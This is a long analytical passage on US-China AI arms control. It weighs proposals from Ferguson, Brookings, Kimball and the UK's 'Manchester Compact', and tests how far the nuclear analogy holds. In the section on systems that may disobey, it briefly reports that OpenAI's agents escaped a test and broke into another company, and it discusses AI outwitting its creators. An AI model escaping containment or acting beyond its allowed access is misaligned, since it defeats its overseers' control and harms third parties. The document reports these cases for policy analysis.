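Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wants much more than a channel. In a June working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares the present to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. American companies had Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, and China had no equal. He thinks Xi could reasonably fear a crippling American cyberattack and act first. The obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and the chipmaker TSMC. China might not need to invade. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to fight over it.

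Ferguson concludes that the two countries should move quickly to détente, the easing of tension that the superpowers reached in the 1970s, with AI arms control at its centre. The United States and China would use their joint lead to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the NPT did with nuclear weapons. American companies would make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He expects China to want a deal because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. He argues that the United States should want one because it cannot afford an open-ended arms race. It has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, and when he wrote, its navy could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz at an acceptable cost.

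Ferguson's argument is weakest in its claim that China would negotiate while it is behind. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its strategic forces until it had caught up, but argues that China's position is different because today's American leaders show less restraint than Truman did. Stalin was also behind and exposed in 1946, and he responded by building his own bomb faster. Chinese leaders have so far asked for chips and a say in the rules, which suggests that they would rather catch up too. There is also little time for Ferguson's non-proliferation plan. He cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Counting from its announcement in April 2026, that period ends in October 2027. Arms control talks have rarely moved so fast, so a deal would probably have to cover a later generation of models.

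His argument about fear is stronger. A Chinese government that expects an American attack is dangerous even if an attack is unlikely, and talks are an easy way to reduce that expectation. This supports regular contact between the two governments even if the treaty he wants is out of reach.

### The case for modest talks

In their July commentary for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander propose limiting the dialogue to an exchange of technical best practice, without negotiations. It would cover cyber threats, the use of AI to make weapons, and systems that fail unpredictably. They would keep export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Dodge and Hochberg, who are more sceptical, expect China to cheat and reject AI arms control altogether.

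A narrow agenda is easier to protect from the wider rivalry, but Beijing may not accept it. Chip controls are the Chinese government's main complaint, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they were still in dispute after Shenzhen. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts expect the new American restrictions to test the détente. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, experts disagree about the controls. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA Group, believes that presenting China's progress as the product of theft and loopholes will make technical safety talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact.

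Mallaby's trade has some logic, since China wants chips more than anything else the United States can supply. But China would receive the chips at once and keep them, while its safety promises would depend on verification methods that are mostly unfinished. The Trump administration has also given away part of what it could have offered. When it opened the way to H200 chip sales in January 2026, it set conditions for the companies involved but asked the Chinese government for no safety commitment.

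Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, point out that China has published no clear agenda for the dialogue and has left the United States to propose many of the topics. They fear that strategic competition will overshadow the talks unless both governments bring their policies closer to their stated aims.

### Proposals on AI in nuclear command

Some experts would start with nuclear weapons, where the two governments have already agreed on a sentence. Researchers at Perry World House expect more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than on most other questions about either AI or nuclear weapons. They argue that an agreement could stay relevant for years, despite the common objection that AI changes too fast for diplomats, because it only has to keep pace with armed forces, which absorb new technology slowly. They add that AI's commercial origins can help,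 because companies' testing standards are partly public and negotiators could refer to them without revealing secret programmes.

In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes that the main nuclear powers formally commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their engineers would then discuss "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use. He also wants governments to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which leave a president only minutes to decide.

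Kimball's last proposal addresses a weakness in the 2024 sentence on human control. A leader with a few minutes and a short list of AI-generated options is formally in control but may do little more than approve what the system recommends. People under stress tend to trust such systems even when the systems' confident answers are wrong. A promise of human control therefore means more if the leader also has time and other sources of information.

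Governments could not easily verify any of this, because no state will let a rival inspect its nuclear command system. They still have a selfish reason to comply, since a faulty warning could start a war that destroys them too. The main obstacle is political. The United States endorsed the principle in 2024 but voted against the UN resolution on the subject a year later, and China abstained.

### The Manchester Compact

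On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four elements:

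- human oversight of AI
- disclosure of risks and incidents
- independent checks
- beneficial use of the technology

Human oversight should be the easiest to agree on, because Washington and Beijing have both endorsed some version of it. Disclosure would give other countries something like the American-Chinese incident channel. At present, they might learn of a runaway system only when it reached their own networks. Independent checks would be the most demanding. Britain's AI Security Institute could carry them out, but China is unlikely to let British testers into its companies, and Burnham has not said who would count as independent. Beneficial use was probably included to attract poorer members, to whom China already offers training and technology.

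The G20's members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. They include the United States, China, Russia and India, so Burnham would not have to build a new forum. The G20 works by consensus and has no permanent staff, and its leaders' declarations are political statements with no legal force. A treaty would go to national parliaments for ratification and would normally define what each state must do, how others can check compliance and how a member may leave. The compact so far has no thresholds, inspectors or penalties. In 2019 the G20 endorsed principles for trustworthy AI, with American and Chinese support, but they did little to restrain the AI race that followed.

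Leaders could adopt an informal text at a single summit, and an American president would not need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. But because the text would need consensus, Trump could block it, and he had rejected global regulation eleven days before Burnham spoke. Britain's best chance may be to ask each government to apply the four elements through its own laws, which would let Trump sign without accepting a global regulator.

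Britain has not yet done this itself. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI in the meantime. Without waiting for other G20 members, Britain could pass a law requiring London-based Google DeepMind to disclose incidents and accept independent checks.

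## Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

The Manchester Compact borrows little from nuclear arms control, but most of the schemes before it borrowed a great deal. Critics usually object that AI is too unlike the bomb for such borrowing to work. Hatz approached this objection by examining what researchers actually do with the comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that paired AI with terms such as "nuclear governance", "arms control" and "IAEA", and followed up the reference lists. She kept a work only if it was mainly about AI's risks or governance, engaged with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. The 43 works that remained fall into four problem areas:

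- the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control
- international security and strategy, including races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within one country

Public debate mostly overlooks the last area, which draws more on nuclear power stations than on bombs. Some authors want AI developers to show in advance that their risks stay below a set threshold, as reactor operators must. Others look to nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator liable for any accident, caps its liability and requires it to carry insurance. These proposals assume only that AI, like a reactor, can fail and cause great damage.

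Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings and bolder options. One concept she cites comes from Stafford and colleagues, who combined theories of nuclear rivalry and patent races and found that safety research can sometimes increase danger. For example, a developer willing to accept up to a 10% chance of disaster would wait a year if releasing its system now carried a 20% chance and waiting reduced that to 8%. If safety research then halved both figures, the developer could release immediately at 10%, exposing the world to more risk than the 8% it would have faced without the research.

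Nuclear history offers warnings for AI policy in the form of policies that failed or rested on a mistake. Hitler decided against a crash bomb programme in June 1942 because his advisers expected it to take three or four years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Ord dates the start of the major American commitment to three months later. The bolder policy options come mainly from 1946, when serious officials proposed that an international body should own every uranium mine. That precedent makes it easier to discuss a world monopoly on advanced AI today.

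Hatz's finding is sound but modest. She excluded work that discussed the comparison without drawing recommendations from a nuclear case, so people who rejected the comparison outright were less likely to be counted. There has also been only one nuclear age, and nobody can test how a different Baruch Plan would have turned out. Even a warning from the nuclear case is useful only if AI is similar in some ways. We can learn about AI from the plan's failure only if rivals today would distrust a leader's offer for the same reasons, so each difference still needs to be checked.

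### Single purpose and general purpose

An atomic bomb can destroy a target or threaten to, but it has no use in ordinary civilian work such as banking or medicine. Fission does have peaceful uses, but *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that a clear line separates them from weapons work. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that are meant to keep their nuclear programs peaceful. Klyman and Piliero find no such line in AI, since a system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

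The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is blurred. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to use in its power stations, and centrifuges that enrich uranium to 4% for a reactor can also enrich it to 90% for a bomb. AI developers have begun to draw a line between acceptable and dangerous uses, as Anthropic did imperfectly with the safeguards on Fable 5. That line hardly exists for open-weight models, because users can cheaply remove the safeguards with a little further training.

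A ban on general-purpose AI would affect nearly every industry, so officials have to restrict only particular uses or the most capable models. Defenders of the nuclear comparison can fairly reply that most of the draft treaties already do this, and that the NPT also had to separate nuclear weapons from peaceful nuclear energy.

### State and private ownership

The American government owned the bomb, the plants and the fissile material. In AI, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting where more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks discussed the comparison. Several objected to Washington's habit of invoking the Manhattan Project. They said the government is not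 the main builder of frontier AI, so it cannot rely on central secrecy or direct control.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, identifies a similarity that other writers have neglected. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree, and members of Congress have proposed limits on first use. The comparison suggests that AI releases should also require a second person's approval. However, a missile does its damage within the hour, while a model does harm only when other people misuse it, often much later. That delay gives governments a chance to intervene if the developer still controls access.

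Gibbons also examines nuclear and AI safety and the Manhattan Project framing. She concludes that the government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A race modeled on the Manhattan Project would leave it less time and space to do so.

The technology commentator Ben Thompson argues that if AI is as powerful as Dario Amodei says, a private company can no more expect to control how governments use it than a private maker of nuclear weapons could (TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026)). This is plausible as a prediction about governments, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports it. But it does not mean that the government would use the technology well, and the California court's ruling for Anthropic shows that a company can still resist.

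*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that AI developers may need the state's help to stop a well-resourced government from stealing their weights. Private ownership therefore affects the order in which the state must act more than whether it is involved. In 1946 American officials could offer to hand over their country's atomic plants because the government owned them, whereas a government making a similar offer today would first need legal authority over its own AI developers. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) likewise argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks and should come first.

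### Sudden demonstration and gradual progress

The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government on the same day that the atomic bomb existed and worked. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment argues in a paper published by the Federation of American Scientists that AI may never have such a moment. If AI keeps improving in steps while armies and companies slowly adopt it, its effects will spread more like those of electricity or aviation.

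Iskander Rehman makes a related point about detection in *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute. In 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test on paper filters. Some senior Americans still refused to believe that the US nuclear monopoly had ended, and Truman seems to have remained doubtful for years. No similar method will detect the first superintelligence, and its own developers may disagree about whether they have built it.

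A government that waits for an unmistakable event may therefore act too late. It would do better to decide in advance which test results would trigger which measures, and to keep testing. The June 2026 order does part of this for cyber abilities. Defenders of the comparison can point out that smaller demonstrations also change policy, as Claude Mythos did in Washington, but Mythos alarmed people who already understood computer security, while anyone could understand a photograph of Hiroshima.

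Some of AI's harms may never happen as a single event. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today’s AI Threat* compares them to nuclear winter, the cooling and famine that could follow a nuclear war, because disinformation and polarisation also spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. The comparison suits those harms better than a runaway agent breaking into a hospital's network.

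### Making material and copying weights

AI and the bomb both depend on scarce physical inputs, which is the best argument for treating chips somewhat like uranium. But a state must produce more plutonium or enriched uranium for each additional bomb, whereas a developer can copy a trained model almost for free. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second can send in a little over two hours.

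Anyone who obtains a model's weights needs chips to run them. A criminal group with eight good processors could use a stolen model, but it could not run the hundred million copies that Aschenbrenner imagined. Controls on chips therefore limit how much a thief can do with a model, but they do little to prevent a cyberattack or the design of a virus, for which one copy may be enough.

Model weights therefore need protection at an earlier stage than nuclear material. The IAEA can raise an alarm when plutonium goes missing and hope to recover it before anyone builds a weapon. Nobody can recover weights after they have spread, so the developer's security and the decision whether to release them matter more than any later inspection.

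### Secrecy and public release

The Manhattan Project tried to keep everything secret, although its scientists knew that the basic physics would not stay hidden. AI developers, by contrast, regularly publish finished models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists major open-weight releases from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Two writers in *Foreign Affairs*, whom Gibbons quotes, consider this the decisive difference because "the world of nuclear weapons holds no comparable analog" to releasing a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve.

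They are right about weapons, though developers still withhold a lot of information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. People who download such a model can use and modify it, but they cannot easily reproduce it or build its successor. The Soviet Union was in nearly the opposite position, because its spies supplied the design for the bomb but it had to build the bomb itself.

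Defenders of the comparison can reply that publishing model weights is a choice, and that governments could forbid it. Officials in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against one. But an American ban would not bind Chinese developers, who publish the best open-weight models. It would also take useful tools from people defending against cyberattacks, as Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model after its break-in showed.

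### How long a lead lasts

The American atomic monopoly lasted 1,505 days, or about 49 months, from the first test in July 1945 to the Soviet one in August 1949. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the equivalent lag in AI as the number of days open-weight models needed to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

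Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, used data on the length of tasks that models can finish to estimate that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. The length of the tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can finish tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 raised to the power 4.4 ÷ 5.5). If the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about seven hours.

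| Lead | Length | Times it fits into the American monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| United States over the Soviet Union, atomic bomb | 49 months | 1 |
| Closed models over open-weight ones, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | 7 to 8 |
| Closed models over the best American open-weight model | 177 days | 8.5 |
| Closed models over open-weight ones, length of task | 4.4 months | 11 |
| Closed models over the best open-weight model | 93 days | 16 |

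These leads differ in kind as well as length. After August 1949 one more government had the bomb, whereas an open-weight release gives the model to anyone with enough chips. The AI lead also keeps moving, because closed models improve while open ones catch up with earlier versions. The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel in that respect. The United States tested its first true one in November 1952 and the Soviet Union in November 1955, so the second American lead lasted about three years.

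Unreleased models may widen the gap. Raschka's figure compares publicly available models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. A company that uses a model internally for six months before release would be about nine months ahead of the best open-weight model. To match the length of the American nuclear monopoly, it would have to withhold the model for almost four years. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, which would narrow the gap between the two countries. Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a follower that has trained specifically for them, and the longer lag in cybersecurity suggests that general scores understate the gap in some areas.

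A lead this short is of little use for bargaining. Baruch presented his plan ten months after Hiroshima, when the United States still had more than three years of its monopoly left. If AI talks took as long to open, an open-weight model would, at the current lag, match today's best public models about seven months before they began. But even three months are valuable to defenders. If a government reviews a new model for 30 days before its release, as the June order allows, and an open-weight model matches it 93 days after release, banks and power companies have about four months to repair the flaws the model can find. In cybersecurity they may have seven or eight months.

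People who expect AI to speed up its own development can reply that the gap between open and closed models will grow. If closed models begin to improve much faster because they do the research themselves, a three-month lead could become a lasting monopoly. For now, Mozilla's trends show open models catching up, with the length of the tasks they can finish doubling every 3.9 months. If the trends for open and closed models both continued, the two would meet in about eleven months, though so few models are a weak basis for a forecast.

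### Weapons and systems that may disobey

A nuclear weapon has no aims, and even the doomsday machine of Cold War fiction would only have done what somebody built it to do. A major fear during the Cold War was that a person would use a nuclear weapon by mistake or without permission, so engineers developed permissive action links, locks that keep a warhead from arming without the right code. Rehman writes in the Modern War Institute essay that nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, whereas AI safety is also about controlling a system that might outwit its creators.

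By 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company, so this difference was no longer hypothetical. It strengthens Katzke and Futerman's argument that even the winner of a race could lose control of its AI, whereas a government with a large nuclear arsenal could expect the weapons to stay in their silos until it launched them. It may also give rivals a stronger reason to cooperate, since each would be in danger from the other's failure as well as from its success.

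Jason Matheny, a former American security official, has called for a permissive action link for AI, a safety device that a country would want its competitors to have too. The United States shared information about the nuclear version with the Soviet Union. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, found that sharing becomes harder as the technology becomes more complex, because each side has to trust the other with sensitive details. AI safety methods are often inseparable from the methods that make a model capable, so this problem may be worse for AI than it was for nuclear weapon locks.

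Defenders of the comparison can reasonably point to the history of nuclear accidents. In November 1979 a training tape caused American warning computers to falsely show a massive Soviet missile attack. Panda argues in his paper for the Federation of American Scientists that the Cuban missile crisis and other dangerous moments came largely from misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations. On this view, AI companies can learn from how nuclear forces vet their staff and practise for emergencies. These lessons would reduce human error around an AI system, but they would not show engineers how to align the system's goals with those of its owners.

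### Agreed and disputed danger

People at the Federation of American Scientists meeting described the risks of nuclear weapons as certain and comparatively well understood, and those of AI as uncertain and changing.

Agreement about nuclear weapons was narrower than it looks in hindsight. Governments agreed about the effects of the blast, but strategists argued for decades about whether anyone could win a nuclear war. Scientists did not publish the theory of nuclear winter until 1983, when the superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads. The superpowers had signed the NPT and SALT without a full account of the danger. Still, they had photographs of two ruined cities, and governments negotiating AI treaties will start with much less agreement about the danger.

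A treaty on AI therefore cannot assume that its members share one estimate of the risk. They could begin with joint tests and incident reports, and agree in advance which findings will trigger stricter limits. The Federation of American Scientists recommends developing norms and confidence-building measures step by step, because its participants doubted that anyone could create an equivalent of the whole non-proliferation system at once.

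Panda (2026) draws a more practical lesson from the nuclear record in *Trust, but P(verify)*. He argues that researchers should prepare verification methods now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and should avoid designing them only for the worst case. He also proposes an exchange between verification experts. Nuclear history supports preparing early. Seismologists spent years learning to tell underground explosions from earthquakes before governments agreed to ban all nuclear tests, and negotiators could use their work when the opportunity came.

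### Electricity, biological weapons and aviation

Researchers at Cambridge have counted 55 comparisons for AI, according to Klyman and Piliero. Three of the more common alternatives to the nuclear comparison match AI on different properties.

| Property | AI in 2026 | Atomic bomb | Electricity | Biological weapons | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | General | Destruction and threats | General | Destruction, from widely useful biology | Transport and war |
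| Main owners | Companies | States | Public and private utilities | States; laboratories hold similar germs | Companies and air forces |
| Arrival | Gradual, with jumps | Sudden | Gradual | Gradual | Gradual |
| Making more | Copy a file | Produce new material | Generate more power | Grow more from a sample | Build another aircraft |
| Openness | Many public models, secret methods | Secret | Public | Public research, secret weapons | Public standards, private designs |
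| Control | May disobey | Follows commands | Predictable | May spread beyond its target | Mostly fails in known ways |
| Danger | Disputed | Agreed | Agreed and limited | Agreed | Agreed and measured |

Electricity is the best guide to how AI will spread through the economy and why a country that uses AI well may gain more than the country that invented it. But the electricity comparison is little help in understanding a technology that might cause a catastrophe. Chakravorti (2026) therefore prefers the nuclear comparison, citing systemic risk, the need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship and inadequate institutions.

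Biological weapons are the closest match to AI in being easy to copy and hard to control. A laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample, and whoever releases a contagious germ cannot control where it spreads. The Biological Weapons Convention also had to ban the use of germs for weapons rather than the germs themselves, because researchers need many of the same ones to make vaccines. Klyman and Piliero suggest that developers of advanced AI should assess its risks in secure facilities before release, much as scientists must for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But armies gave up biological weapons partly because they found them unreliable. They want AI very much, so they would be giving up far more under a ban on military AI.

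Aviation is the best working example of safety rules for a useful product. Regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, and investigators study each crash so that manufacturers can prevent the next. The AI Frontiers commentary, which favoured the ICAO, also names the US Food and Drug Administration as a model. Certification is harder for AI, because a model can be excellent at one task and unexpectedly bad at a similar one. Learning from crashes also works only if the harm from the first crash is tolerable. Nuclear history remains more useful for the worst risks, since governments had to prevent a nuclear war without having one to learn from.

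Some of the most useful precedents limit conduct rather than technology. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to steal commercial secrets through cyberattacks, although both countries kept the ability to do so. The American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricts dangerous manoeuvres and requires advance notice of some of them, and Klyman and Piliero think a similar rule could cover AI incidents or the start of large training runs. They also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the United States would be responsible for damage that OpenAI's agents did in China, for example.
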